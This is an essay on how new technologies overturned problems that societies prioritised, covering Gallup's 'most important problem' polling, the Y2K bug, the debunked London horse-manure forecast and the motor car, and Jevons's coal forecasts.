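# How new technologies overturned the problems societies had put first, and what forecasters expected instead

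## What it means for a technology to overturn a problem

New technologies change both which problems a society has and how well it copes with them. Horses covered the streets of nineteenth-century cities in manure. British writers and politicians argued over how long the country's coal would last. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world's bread-eaters would run short of wheat within about thirty years, and in the 1960s several biologists expected enormous famines. Cars, oil, synthetic fertiliser and new crop varieties shrank or removed these problems, but some of the same inventions created others that few people had considered priorities. Historians and economists have argued about such cases for decades, and people who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now cite them, usually in disputes over which problems to work on today.

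These cases require care because they make good stories, and people retell the striking reversals while forgetting the forecasts that came out uneventfully. Showing that a technology overturned a problem takes more than a worried past and a surprising present. It requires evidence that people at the time put the problem near the top, that the problem shrank, and that technology was the main reason.

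### How to show that people ranked a problem high

A problem counts as prioritised if official inquiries, spending, press coverage or polls from the time show that a society ranked it high. A speech about the old days, written fifty years later, does not count. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. A parliamentary inquiry proves that politicians took a question seriously, but little about anyone else. Budgets lag behind worries, and lobbying influences them. Editors favour what is new. Polls come closest to showing how the public ranked problems, but systematic polling only began in the 1930s, too late to measure concern about the horses, the coal or Crookes's wheat.

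The longest-running measure of this kind comes from the American polling company Gallup, which asks people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Gallup (2025) dates the first reading to September 1935, when Americans put unemployment, the federal budget, keeping out of war and taxes at the top, although Gallup's *Race Relations as the Nation's Most Important Problem* gives 1939 as the start. At the end of 2025 people most often named government or politics, followed by immigration, the economy, the cost of living and national disunity. No invention abolished taxes or unemployment in those ninety years, so a problem can leave the top of the list simply because people now name other problems more often.

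Energy is a better test, because technology plausibly helped reduce public concern about it. In late 1976 energy was not among the seven or so most common answers. Resources' *Public Perceptions of the Energy Problem*, a review of the polls, reports that 23% of respondents volunteered it by March 1977, after a winter of regional gas and fuel-oil shortages and with a presidential energy programme on the way. Gallup found 21% in May 2001. In March 2017 almost nobody named energy or petrol prices. Gallup's *U.S. Energy Concerns Continue to Diminish; Near Record Lows* gives cheap petrol as a likely reason, and perhaps also public awareness of shale oil and gas, of wind and solar power, and of more efficient cars and houses.

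Gallup's question measures attention, so those three readings can't show on their own that technology overturned a problem. The size of the problem has to be measured separately, in prices, tonnes or deaths. The share of Americans naming energy rose from 3% in April 2001 to 21% a month later, when California had just been through rolling blackouts. Neither engines nor oil reserves change that fast. Petrol can also become expensive again. Rowland reported in *Poll* (2026) that American petrol prices rose 34% in the year to September 2026, and that 46% of registered voters that October put inflation among their top three issues. That figure came from a different pollster, which used a fixed list of issues, so it cannot extend Gallup's series.

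Race relations show that a problem can remain unsolved even when few people name it. The share of Americans who named race was 9% in 1948 and 52% in September 1963, after the March on Washington. It was negligible for most of the rest of the century after the 1960s, but was 19% in June 2020, after the killing of George Floyd. Frank Newport of Gallup calls race a latent concern, always in the background and prominent when events prompt it.

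A problem can also rank first in a society when only a minority names it, as energy did with 23% and 21%. Rankings differ by age too. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that in a 2025 international Gallup survey, about four in ten Americans aged 35 and over named politics and government, compared with about two in ten younger Americans.

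Comparing years also takes some arithmetic, because Gallup accepts more than one answer. The answers of May 2001, for example, add up to 127%. In *Gallup's Most Important Problem Data Codebook*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2015) divide each figure by its poll's total, which would turn the 21% for energy into about 17%, and then average each year's polls. Their data set has few or no polls for some early years, with none for 1953 or 1955 and only one for 1963, the year of the 52% figure for race.

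### Four outcomes

An overturned problem is one that a society prioritised but that later became minor, or turned into its opposite, largely because technology changed. Whether technology was the main cause can be disputed, since laws, prices and habits usually changed too.

People may use substitution, which means replacing the thing that caused a problem rather than treating the problem itself. For example, motor vehicles rid city streets of manure by replacing horses.

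Or people may attack the problem on purpose until it is gone. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, which it intensified in 1967, reached the last natural case in 1977. Freeze-dried vaccine and a better needle helped, but vaccination dated from 1796, and the campaign mostly added organisation and persistence. The difference between directed work and substitution matters to anyone deciding what to work on, because early concern about a problem proves worthwhile when directed work solves it. When substitution ends a problem, much of the effort spent treating it may have been wasted, and the people who ended it may have been thinking about something else.

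A shortage can also become a surplus, or the reverse. Governments that once feared too many births now, in many countries, fear too few.

Finally, there may be a replacement problem, a new problem created by the technology that removed the old one. It can accompany any of the other outcomes, and one case can show several at once. For example, refrigerators in the 1920s could explode, so chemists looked for a safer refrigerant (directed work). They found it by swapping one substance for another (substitution), but the new compounds, fluorocarbons, later turned out to damage the ozone layer (a replacement problem).

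### Neighbouring ideas

Several older concepts partly describe how a technology overturns a problem. Writers often use them interchangeably, but they apply under different conditions.

Robert K. Merton's concept of unanticipated consequences is the widest. In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), Merton, a sociologist, examined results of deliberate action that the actor did not foresee. He warned against assuming that unforeseen results are undesirable. Among the causes he listed were ignorance, error, wanting the immediate result so much that the actor ignores other results, and basic values that rule out considering further results. He added that a public prediction can defeat itself by changing what people do. Merton's definition requires that the actor did not foresee the result, whereas someone may have foreseen a replacement problem and been ignored.

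In a poll, a problem the public has lost interest in can look exactly like one that has been solved. In a 1972 essay on environmental concern, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a bad condition exists, but mainly experts notice it. In the second, some event alarms the public, which is confident of a quick cure. In the third, people learn what the cure would cost and who would have to give something up. In the fourth, interest declines. In the fifth, the issue settles at a low level of attention, with occasional revivals. The condition doesn't have to improve at any stage. Gallup's readings on race and energy partly fit this pattern, so a falling line in a poll cannot establish that a technology overturned a problem.

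In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), written for regulators and doctors, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener describe interventions that reduce a "target risk" and thereby raise a "countervailing risk", as when a drug relieves a headache but irritates the stomach. They sort these trade-offs by whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The scheme requires someone who set out to reduce a risk and could, at least in principle, have weighed both risks beforehand. Many replacement problems had no such person behind them, since people bought cars, for example, to get around.

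The term "revenge effects" comes from the historian Edward Tenner's 1996 book *Why Things Bite Back*. An interview with him in Invention & Technology, also titled *Why Things Bite Back*, defines them as unforeseen results that create new problems or undo existing solutions to old ones. In the book, Tenner does not count every new problem as a revenge effect. He calls baldness after chemotherapy a side effect, but a second, equally lethal cancer caused by the chemotherapy is a revenge effect because it defeats the purpose of the treatment. His office example is networked computers, which people expected to eliminate paper but which increased its use. A problem that replaces an old one need not defeat the technology's purpose in this way. Exhaust fumes, for example, were a new problem, but they did not bring back the manure they replaced.

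Tenner also told Invention & Technology that the typical problems of the late nineteenth century were large and sudden, while those of the late twentieth were slow. For example, theatres hung asbestos curtains to protect against catastrophic fires, and asbestos later became notorious for causing cancer. If he is right, the problems that follow a successful technology will tend to be harder to see than the ones it solved, because slow harms may show up only in statistics and long-term studies, which experts can dispute. This is best treated as a hypothesis, since Tenner said the pattern had struck him while writing and gave examples but no count.

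Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, argued in *Technopessimism Is Bunk* (2013) that progress solves problems but, more often than not, creates new ones as side effects, which further progress then has to solve. Coal gave industry more power than watermills or horses but also caused London's smog. Poisons killed mosquitoes and microbes until many of them grew resistant. Contraception freed people from unwanted pregnancies but left ageing societies with fewer workers for each pensioner. Mokyr was still optimistic about technology, which he thought takes two steps forward and one step back, and he saw more technology as the sensible response to the setbacks.

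Mokyr's three examples are different kinds of problem. Smog is strictly a replacement problem. Resistance is the old problem returning, which is closer to Tenner's account, and ageing is closer to a reversal, from too many births to too few. Three well-chosen examples are also thin support for "more often than not", which is a claim about frequency. The essay does show that the sequence has recurred in quite different fields. Whether the next fix will always arrive in time remains open, and Mokyr himself wrote that none of it is guaranteed.

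### The Year 2000 bug

The year 2000 problem does not fit the definition, although it seems to. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 in 1999 and get 34. A year later it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Nobody knew how many payrolls, power stations and hospital systems relied on such calculations.

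The year 2000 computer bug was a priority. The US Senate set up a special committee on it in 1998, and the Department of Commerce estimated American spending on repairs at about $100 billion. Very little happened on 1 January 2000, and within weeks the bug had become a standard example of a false alarm.

The year 2000 computer fault was real. Years before the date, shop tills were failing on credit cards that expired in 2000, and a Michigan grocer went to court over it. Programmers rewrote dates with four-digit years, replaced whole systems, or set software to read low two-digit years as 20xx and high ones as 19xx. Some errors still got through. A laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

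But sceptics of the Y2K repairs, including the economist John Quiggin, pointed out that countries and small firms that had done little to prepare came through about as well as those that had done a great deal. Defenders of the repairs answer that the unprepared relied less on computers and benefited from corrections other people had paid for, since much of the world runs the same software. Both sides could be partly right. The evidence is compatible with essential repairs to critical systems and a good deal of overspending elsewhere, though no one can test what would have happened without the repairs.

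By this definition, the bug was a prioritised problem that became minor, but it was not overturned, because no new technology made two-digit dates irrelevant. People fixed the faulty lines of code or threw out the machines that held them, which is directed work with some substitution. A quiet outcome can follow either successful prevention or a groundless fear, and telling which requires a record of what people did in between.

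### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, which events can show to be right or wrong. A conditional projection is a claim only about what would follow if a trend continued. In Gallup's polling, for example, mentions of energy rose from 3% to 21% between April and May 2001. If they had kept rising by 18 points a month, they would have reached 93% by September. That arithmetic is correct whatever happened in September, but it would have been absurd as a forecast. By March 2002, when terrorism was uppermost in people's minds, Gallup found that 22% called the energy situation "very serious", down from 58% the previous May.

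Alarming statements in old documents often have this form, usually with compound rather than linear growth. A quantity that starts at *x* and grows by a fraction *g* each year reaches *x*(1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* years, and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years and reaches about 19 times its original size in a century. The projection depends on whether *g* stays constant, which can't be determined from the formula.

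Authors turn a projection into a forecast, sometimes without noticing, when they add that the trend will hold or recommend measures that make sense only if it does. Later readers can judge them unfairly by counting every conditional projection as a failed prophecy, or by excusing an author who plainly expected disaster because the text says "if". A warning such as "Unless programmers repair the software, it will fail" is conditional on nobody acting, and people give such warnings so that somebody will act. This is another case of Merton's self-defeating prediction. A warning that did not come true may therefore have been wrong, or it may have been very useful because it led people to prevent the failure.

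The same four questions apply to every case. First, what did people fear, and on what evidence? The answer has to come from what they wrote, because popular accounts can misquote them. Charles Duell, the American patent commissioner, is famous for declaring in 1899 that everything that could be invented already had been, but Mokyr quotes him as writing nearly the opposite. Second, what did people expect to happen, and did they mean it as a forecast or as a conditional projection? Third, what did happen, and how much of it was due to a change in technology? Fourth, did anyone identify the replacement problem in print before the new technology had spread too far for the warning to be useful?

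## City horses and the motor car

The best-known case is doubtful on the first of these questions, because nobody can find the forecast it rests on. In the usual story, The Times of London predicted in 1894 that nine feet of horse manure would cover every street in the city within fifty years. Four years later, delegates to the world's first international planning conference, in New York, found the problem so hopeless that they went home after three of the scheduled ten days. The story ends with the arrival of the motor car and the disappearance of the manure.

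### The legend

The crisis gets its name from *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), which also contains both episodes. The historian Stephen Davies wrote it for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American libertarian think tank. He names sources for his horse numbers but none for the forecast or the conference. Bardi (2016), in *Climate Change and the Horse Manure Catastrophe*, looked for the Times article and found nothing. Bardi's *The Impossible Battle against Fake News* (2018) reports that Rose Wild wrote in The Times in January 2018 that the newspaper had never run such a headline. The closest item in The Times is a complaint about dust and mud from 8 June 1894, which contains no prediction.

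The arithmetic is also wrong. Lee Jackson's *Dirty Old London* puts the city's horses at 300,000 by the 1890s and their dung at 1,000 tons a day. If nobody had removed any for fifty years, that would have come to about 18 million tons, or very roughly 18 million cubic metres. Spread nine feet deep, it would have covered six or seven square kilometres, about 2% of the County of London, and streets take up far more of a city than that.

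The manure projection was a joke before it became a legend. In a 1972 New York Times review of *The Limits to Growth*, Passell, Roberts and Ross borrowed a remark from the British editor Norman Macrae that the trends of the 1880s, if extended, would show modern cities buried under horse manure. Macrae made up this conditional projection long after the 1880s to mock extrapolation. In Davies's version, somebody makes it as a forecast in 1894. Whether one version grew out of the other is unknown, but it would be an easy mistake to make.

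The conference is doubtful for other reasons. *Crisis of 1894* (2020), an investigation on the personal website The Attic of Gallimaufry, notes that accounts from the period mention a planning meeting at about that time, so some gathering probably took place, but nobody has produced its minutes. It can hardly have been the first international planning conference. *A Familiar Ring* (2009) describes a meeting in Washington in May 1909 as the first assembly of the American city planning movement. An international conference in London in 1910 drew more than 1,000 architects and planners, although Whyte argues in *The 1910 Royal Institute of British Architects' Conference* that it was less international than historians had claimed. Whyte's *Ghent Planning Congress 1913* calls the Belgian event, which had delegates from 22 governments and 150 cities, the first genuinely international conference.

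The story still circulates despite corrections. 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple* now carries a note that some details of the crisis and the conference "have proven to be unsubstantiated", but Utrecht University's *The Great Manure Crisis*, a page from a project about the future, still presents the Times forecast as fact. Jon Gauthier has also used the case of the city horse in disputes over AI safety research.

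### The problem that cities did have

Around 1900, American cities had between three and three and a half million horses, according to the historian Joel Tarr's *Urban Pollution* in American Heritage. Estimates for individual cities vary because the American census did not count urban horses in the nineteenth century. The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City* gives Manhattan 130,000 horses in 1900 and Chicago 74,000, while American Heritage gives Chicago 83,330. For London, estimates around the turn of the century run from 200,000 to 450,000. The firmest London figures cover only parts of the trade. Gordon's *The Horse World of London* (1893) allowed two horses for each of the 11,297 cabs the police had licensed, or about 22,600 cab horses.

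Each new steam railway line created more work for city horses, because goods had to be carted to and from the stations. Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, reports that the number of teamsters in ten large American cities rose by 328% between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose by 105%. Greene similarly argues in *Horses at Work* that machinery in general widened the range of jobs that needed a horse. This earlier wave of technology had therefore made the manure problem worse. Clay McShane and Joel Tarr cite a July 1881 New York Times editorial on how indispensable the city horse had become, according to *Review of The Horse in the City* (2009).

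Sanitary experts of the early twentieth century estimated that a city horse produced fifteen to thirty pounds of manure a day, with an average of about 22. Later writers have tended to give higher figures. Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner's *SuperFreakonomics* (2009) gives 35 pounds, and the American Museum of Natural History's *In The City* gives up to 45. Milwaukee in 1907 had 12,500 horses and 350,000 people, and the horses produced 133 tons a day, about three-quarters of a pound for every resident. In 1900 health officials in Rochester, New York, calculated that the city's 15,000 horses produced enough manure in a year to cover an acre to a height of 175 feet and breed sixteen billion flies. The Rochester figure is the real counterpart to the nine feet in London, but the officials were describing a year's output, not predicting that it would be left to pile up.

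For a long time cities could sell their horse manure. New York spent about $26,000 on street cleaning in 1803 and sold the manure for more than $29,000. As the number of horses grew, farmers near the cities had more manure than they could use, and by the end of the century stable owners were paying people to take it away. Morris reports heaps forty and even sixty feet high on vacant lots in New York.

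Doctors worried most about the flies. In the late 1890s insurance actuaries found more typhoid and other infectious disease among people who worked in livery stables or lived near them. L. O. Howard, chief entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, named the housefly the "typhoid fly" and campaigned against it. Flies carry germs from filth to food, and Morris cites studies that trace outbreaks of typhoid and infant diarrhoea to surges in the fly population. But cities also had bad water and open cesspits, so nobody can say what share of the sickness came from horses.

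Horses also fell, on average about once every hundred miles, and drivers often shot an injured animal where it lay. New York removed some 15,000 carcasses from its streets in 1880, or 41 a day, and Chicago removed nearly 10,000 as late as 1912. A handbook on refuse collection advised using low-slung trucks, since a dead horse weighed about 1,300 pounds. In the 1890s, a writer in Scientific American complained that traffic noise made conversation almost impossible on the busiest New York streets.

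Manure was therefore a priority, but as a chronic problem rather than an impending catastrophe. By 1880 almost every American city with more than 30,000 people employed street cleaners, and in London about 8,000 sweepers went out every night, according to The History of London's *Horses and carriages in the Victorian era*. Officials measured the problem and magazines ran articles about it, but the evidence shows no despair. Bardi points out that nobody set up anything like the UN's climate panel for manure, and American city governments tended to clean hardest when cholera or yellow fever threatened and to slacken afterwards.

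### Brooms, trams and trucks

Cities were working to clean up after horses before cars replaced them. In the 1890s George Waring, a drainage engineer, turned New York's street sweepers into a professional service, and other American cities copied him. He pushed for laws that made owners stable their horses overnight instead of leaving them in the street. His crews collected manure to sell as fertiliser and carcasses to sell for glue, and dumped what they couldn't sell. Morris writes of a "tremendous effect", but gives no measurement of how much dirt remained.

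Electric trams replaced horses in public transport at about the same time. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Autos* (1986), Richmond, Virginia, opened an electric tramway in 1888, and most large American cities had electric trams by 1900. In 1890, New York and Brooklyn still used 22,000 horses and mules just to pull streetcars.

But those 22,000 were a small part of the total. New York and Brooklyn had between 150,000 and 175,000 horses in 1880, most of them hauling freight or making deliveries that trams could not make, such as bringing coal to a cellar. Manhattan alone still had 130,000 in 1900. The big fall came later. The Breeders' Gazette reported 128,224 horses in New York City in 1910, 108,036 in 1917 and 75,740 in 1919. The city's health authorities counted 50,053 in 1924 and 22,156 about seven years later, a drop of 83% since 1910. According to Time, they took the last census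 because they still wanted to eliminate houseflies.

Motor vehicles spread over the same years. Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912, when traffic counts in New York first showed more cars than horses. The city's last horse-drawn streetcar stopped running in 1917. Horses lasted longest in freight work. PBS SoCal's *When L.A. Was a Horse-Powered Town* gives much of the credit for the switch to trucks to the Liberty truck of 1917, which had a heavy chassis that the federal government helped pay for during the First World War. By 1924 Los Angeles had banned horse-drawn vehicles from its centre at rush hour. In the mid-1920s Time put the usual number of horses in American cities at 1.8 million, just over half the estimate for 1900.

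London may have lost its horses faster. In March 1910 Commercial Motor's *London's 110,000 Horses* claimed that the number of horses in the county had fallen from 450,000 to 110,000 in four or five years. The magazine served the motor trade, and its starting figure is the highest anyone gives. If the county started with 300,000 horses, the fall was 63%, and if it started with 200,000, the fall was 45%. Even 45% would be quick. The London General Omnibus Company was getting rid of sixty horses a week.

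### What people expected of the car

Commercial Motor also forecast that motor vehicles would cut the number of horses in London by another three-quarters, to about 26,000, by the end of 1915. It expected municipal spending on building, cleaning and maintaining roads to fall to half or less of what it had been when traffic was horse-drawn.

Reformers had made similar promises for electric power. Carroll Wright, the US Commissioner of Labor, wrote in 1892 that the bad air from so many animals was reason enough to remove them from the streets. Once petrol engines improved, writers made the same argument for the car. Scientific American judged the motor vehicle "always noiseless or nearly so" and thought that replacing the horse would "benefit the public health to an almost incalculable degree". A writer in American City calculated that a good truck did two and a half times the work of a horse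 in the same time and caused a quarter of the congestion. In Italy, the Corriere della Sera had expected as early as January 1896 that cars would rid the streets of manure.

In Appleton's Magazine in 1908, Harold Bolce estimated that horses cost New York about $100 million a year. Another writer counted 120,000 horses in the city that year, which makes the cost more than $800 per horse. Bolce included hospitals, street cleaning, slow deliveries and traffic jams. He also assigned a money value to the lives of the 20,000 New Yorkers who he said died each year of diseases carried in dust, which he blamed mainly on manure. Those deaths account for much of the total and are its weakest part, because nobody could tell how many of them manure had caused.

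Others hoped for a new way of living. In 1904 the New York Independent pictured factory workers who would "glide away in their own comfortable vehicles to their little farms", twenty or thirty miles off. This describes the commuter suburb well, four years before Ford's Model T. The Independent saw long daily drives purely as a benefit and did not consider workers who would have no other way of getting home.

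Some people doubted that the car would catch on. Writing in the Chautauquan in 1895, Robert Seymour conceded that cheap horses might be doomed but expected handsome ones to last. He asked readers to imagine Napoleon crossing the Alps on a bicycle. A contributor to Lippincott's Magazine thought Americans were too fond of horses to give them up.

The enthusiasts were right that motor vehicles would bring cleaner streets, fewer flies and cheaper deliveries. American Heritage acknowledges this but calls them "extremely shortsighted". Their mistake was mostly to compare one motor vehicle with one horse and wagon, a comparison the motor vehicle usually won, without asking how many motor vehicles there would be. Chicago Public Library's *Technology That Changed Chicago* reports that the city had three vehicles of any kind per 100 people in 1908 and 42 motor vehicles per 100 in 2000. A fourteenfold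 rise in vehicles per person cancels out any improvement per vehicle.

Congestion was the first problem to return. By 1924 the Literary Digest was worried that citizens thought more about parking than about the League of Nations, and the head of Atlanta's planning committee called the traffic "well-nigh unbearable". Cars also failed to bring the promised savings on roads, at least in America, where by 1930 every state was taxing petrol to build more roads. Smog followed in New York and Los Angeles, and exhaust also added lead from petrol and carbon dioxide to the air.

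Many people feared the car itself. A rhyme from its early years called the motor "a wild beast" that "butts you till you're dead", and Mitchell, South Dakota, banned cars altogether. Lawmakers had worried about collisions and frightened horses well before that. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam engines on the road to two miles an hour in towns and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. When Parliament freed light motor vehicles from these rules in 1896, it exempted only those built to give off no visible smoke. These rules dealt with the danger and dirt of a single vehicle, and they are not evidence that anyone expected mass deaths, invisible pollution or cities in which people could not manage without a car. The optimists' articles don't show that nobody expected these problems, because historians chose those articles to illustrate optimism, and some newspaper of 1905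 may well contain a warning they haven't read.

### Deaths in the street

Horses bolted, kicked and trampled people, and their carriages had poor brakes and tipped over easily. Morris compares the toll from horses with that from cars, which modern retellings should also do. But he repeats both halves of the manure legend as fact, so his numbers should be checked.

In New York, he reports, horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in 1900, and cars killed 344 in 2003. He concludes that the death rate per person was about 75% higher in the age of the horse. That figure seems too high. The city had 3.44 million people in the 1900 census and about 8.1 million in 2003, which gives 5.8 deaths per 100,000 people in 1900 and 4.2 in 2003. The rate was still higher in 1900, but by a little under 40%.

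For Chicago, Morris counts deaths per vehicle instead. In 1916 horses killed 16.9 people for every 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles, nearly seven times the city's rate per car in 1997. But Chicago had far more cars per resident in 1997 than horse-drawn vehicles per resident in 1916. If the library's ratios of vehicles to residents for 1908 and 2000 roughly held in 1916 and 1997, horses killed about 5 Chicagoans per 100,000 in 1916 and cars killed about 10 per 100,000 in 1997. Deaths per resident had about doubled, even though each vehicle had become far safer. This is a rough estimate from mismatched years, but it shows the opposite trend from New York.

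Both comparisons also skip the decades that matter most. The cars of 1997 and 2003 had seat belts and drove on streets with traffic lights, and ambulances took the injured to modern hospitals. A fair test of what the car did when it arrived would need death rates for the same cities in the 1920s and 1930s. The public mood of those years suggests that the car would compare poorly. In 1923 people in Cincinnati campaigned for a device that would keep every car in the city below 25 miles an hour. Motoring groups had already begun to teach pedestrians to keep out of the way, and to mock those who didn't as "jaywalkers", from "jay", meaning a bumpkin.

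### Who cleaned up the cities?

Levitt, an economist, and Dubner, a journalist, wrote that the largest cities "could not survive without the horse but couldn't survive with it, either", until the car rescued them. From this they concluded that innovation solves problems, and that further innovation will solve any new ones it creates.

In *Did Cars Save Our Cities From Horses?* (Nautilus, 2013), the science journalist Brandon Keim questioned the idea in its title, with help from the historians Martin Melosi, Peter Norton and Christopher Wells. Melosi objected to the idea of a "clean break" between horses and cars, because several decades of electric streetcars came between them. Norton and Wells saw manure as a fairly small part of a much larger waste problem. For most of the late nineteenth century, American cities had no municipal rubbish collection, factories dumped their waste into rivers,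 and households threw theirs into the gutter. Political action produced the sewers, sanitation laws and public cleaning that dealt with this waste. Cars then required further political decisions to pave roads, tax petrol and make businesses provide parking.

Other writers tend to agree. Jefferson (2024), in *Horse Manure Fake News*, says that regulation and paid street cleaners usually solved the manure problem long before cars were widespread, though he gives no figures for any city. Steinberg, in *Death of the Organic City*, credits sanitary reformers and electric streetcars with ending the city's role as a "manure factory". Ann Norton Greene emphasises public opinion. According to the summary of her book in The Scientist's *Horse sense*, Americans came to see horses as dirty and dangerous partly because the young car industry told them so.

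Keim is right about the sequence for passengers, and right that brooms and sewers came before mass motoring. But the horse counts weaken the stronger claim that social reform did as much as technology to end the manure problem. Sweeping only moves manure, and New York still had 128,000 horses in 1910, after Waring and the trams. Those horses went when trucks and cars arrived. Keim himself says that early motor vehicles mostly hauled freight, which was the work most of the remaining horses did. The electric tram, his main alternative to the car, was also a new technology. He also dates the car too late when he puts the personal automobile nearly half a century off, since one American in five owned a car by 1927.

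Opinion probably mattered less than cost. A bus company getting rid of sixty horses a week was unlikely to be doing so because of a magazine article. Davies argues that feed and stabling grew more expensive until people had good reason to look for an alternative. But he is wrong to conclude that people solved the problem when "left to themselves". *Miles per oat* (2008), drawing on Greene's book, notes that cyclists had campaigned since the 1880s for state and national governments to take over road building from local authorities. The federal government put $75 million into rural roads in 1916, and a truck developed with federal funding helped to end the use of horses for freight.

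Manure therefore counts as an overturned problem, mostly because trams and then motor vehicles replaced horses. Cities dealt with the rest of the street filth deliberately, using sewers and refuse carts, and would have had to do so whatever pulled the wagons. This one case is not nearly enough to support Levitt and Dubner's larger lesson. Bardi compares people who draw that lesson to a turkey that has been fed every day of its life and expects to be fed at Thanksgiving. The car's record also gives the lesson little support, since a century later cities still have the traffic jams that the car was supposed to clear.

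## Running out of coal, and the carbon it left

The British alarm about coal is far better documented than the one about manure, because the economist William Stanley Jevons published both his reasons and his arithmetic. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he warned that more expensive coal would check Britain's growth within a century. In the preface to the second edition, he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and explained that he meant the end of rapid progress, not the end of the nation. Some readers had already misunderstood him. A newspaper correspondent credited him with forecasting 576 million Britons by 1961, a figure he disowned.

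### Why growth had to stop

Jevons began by claiming that British power rested on cheap coal. Coal powered steam engines and smelted iron, and Britain burned more of it than all other countries combined. Continental inventors had led in most of the industrial arts that did not need coal, so Jevons saw cheap fuel as Britain's one special advantage.

Deeper coal also cost more to mine. Britain's deepest mine went down about 2,500 feet, and another deep pit, Monkwearmouth, had taken twenty years to complete. Owners risked capital on a deep shaft and paid interest for years before they sold any coal. Jevons estimated that an average depth of 2,000 feet would double the price of fuel, and that 4,000 feet would raise it much further, though he couldn't say by how much.

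Compound growth in coal output created the pressure to dig deeper. Reliable national returns, which began only in 1854, showed output rising by 3.26% a year up to 1863, or by 3.7% a year between the boom years 1854 and 1861. Jevons settled on 3.5%. At that rate, output would grow from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to about 2,607 million tons in 1961 (83.6 × 1.035^100).

The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface. At the 1861 rate of use, this would have lasted almost a thousand years. But if use grows by a fraction *g* each year, a stock that would last *s* years at present use lasts only about ln(1 + *gs*)/*g* years. With *s* at 993 and *g* at 0.035, the coal would last about 102 years, and 50% more coal would add only about eleven years. Jevons saw this, and wrote that the size of the stock had more effect on how high growth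 could go than on how long it could last.

He introduced his total for the coming century with the words "always hypothetically". The figure for 1961 was a conditional projection, which he used to show that the trend could not continue. His actual forecast was that Britain would notice a check on its growth within a century, and that fuel prices would damage its trade "perhaps within a lifetime".

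He did not think imports could solve the problem. Carrying enough coal from America would take about 1,200 ships the size of the Great Eastern, the giant steamship of the day. The coal would cost at least 40 shillings a ton on arrival, when the best coal at Newcastle cost 9 shillings. He expected manufacturers to move to where the coal was instead.

### Better engines and other fuels

Jevons thought that using coal more efficiently would increase total consumption, whereas many people expected engineers to make coal last longer. If a better furnace needs half as much coal for each ton of iron, iron becomes cheaper, and if buyers then want more than twice as much of it, the furnaces burn more coal in total than before. Scottish ironmasters had cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount, yet their total consumption had risen tenfold, so they must have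 been making at least thirty times as much iron.

Steam engines similarly spread as they became cheaper to run. Jevons joked that Thomas Savery's early engine "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high", meaning that nobody could afford to run it. By his figures, the average pumping engine of 1859 did nearly ten times as much work per measure of coal as that of 1769, or about seven times as much if, as he suspected, the later figures used a heavier measure.

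Economists now call this the Jevons paradox. It occurs only when demand grows faster than efficiency, which is more likely for a material that industry is just learning to use than for one that everybody already has. Jevons exempted household fires, which accounted for about a third of consumption, because thrift there would save coal. His Scottish example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because railways and shipyards would have needed more iron even if furnaces had not improved.

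Jevons then went through the possible substitutes. Wind was irregular, and the Dowlais ironworks alone would have needed 1,000 large windmills. Britain had few good waterfalls, and silt would fill tidal basins. Replacing coal with wood would take forests two and a half times the area of the United Kingdom. Electricity could carry power but not create it, and the generators of the time ran on steam. He compared the popular faith in electricity to an earlier age's faith in perpetual motion.

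Jevons gave petroleum one paragraph. He granted that it was better than coal for many purposes, but it cost about £15 a ton, more than thirty times the Newcastle price of coal. He called it "the Essence of Coal", distilled from coal either underground or by people, and thought natural supplies were much scarcer than coal. He therefore concluded that using more petroleum would use up coal faster. This was his worst mistake, since most petroleum formed from marine plankton and was plentiful.

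*William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) also says his chief error concerned substitutes, which it finds ironic because he knew that coal had itself replaced charcoal in the iron trade. But Jevons also argued that any new source of power was unlikely to favour Britain as coal had done. If somebody learned to collect sunbeams, he wrote, the discovery "would simply destroy our peculiar industrial supremacy". His prediction fits the first century of oil quite well, since Britain had very little oil until the North Sea fields of the 1970s.

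### The alarm of 1866

*The Coal Question* sold slowly at first but, according to *Frightening the ‘Landed Fogies’* (1991), became famous after the publisher sent free copies to eminent people. William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied in February 1866 that the book had strengthened his conviction that Britain should reduce its national debt. In April the philosopher and member of parliament John Stuart Mill praised it in the Commons. According to socialscience.international's *When John Stuart Mill Cited William Stanley Jevons*, he argued that his own generation and perhaps the next one or two could repay the debt more easily than later ones. Gladstone then devoted half of his budget speech to the debt.

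Jevons had proposed repayment to compensate later generations for more expensive fuel. Gladstone already wanted it, so the book gave him a new argument for it. Others objected to planning so far ahead. The Spectator's *A coalowner on coal*, published that June, remarked that "no one out of Laputa legislates for a thousand years hence", Laputa being the island of impractical scholars in *Gulliver's Travels*. The magazine thought that science might be only at its beginning. It was right about that, but Jevons was writing about a single century.

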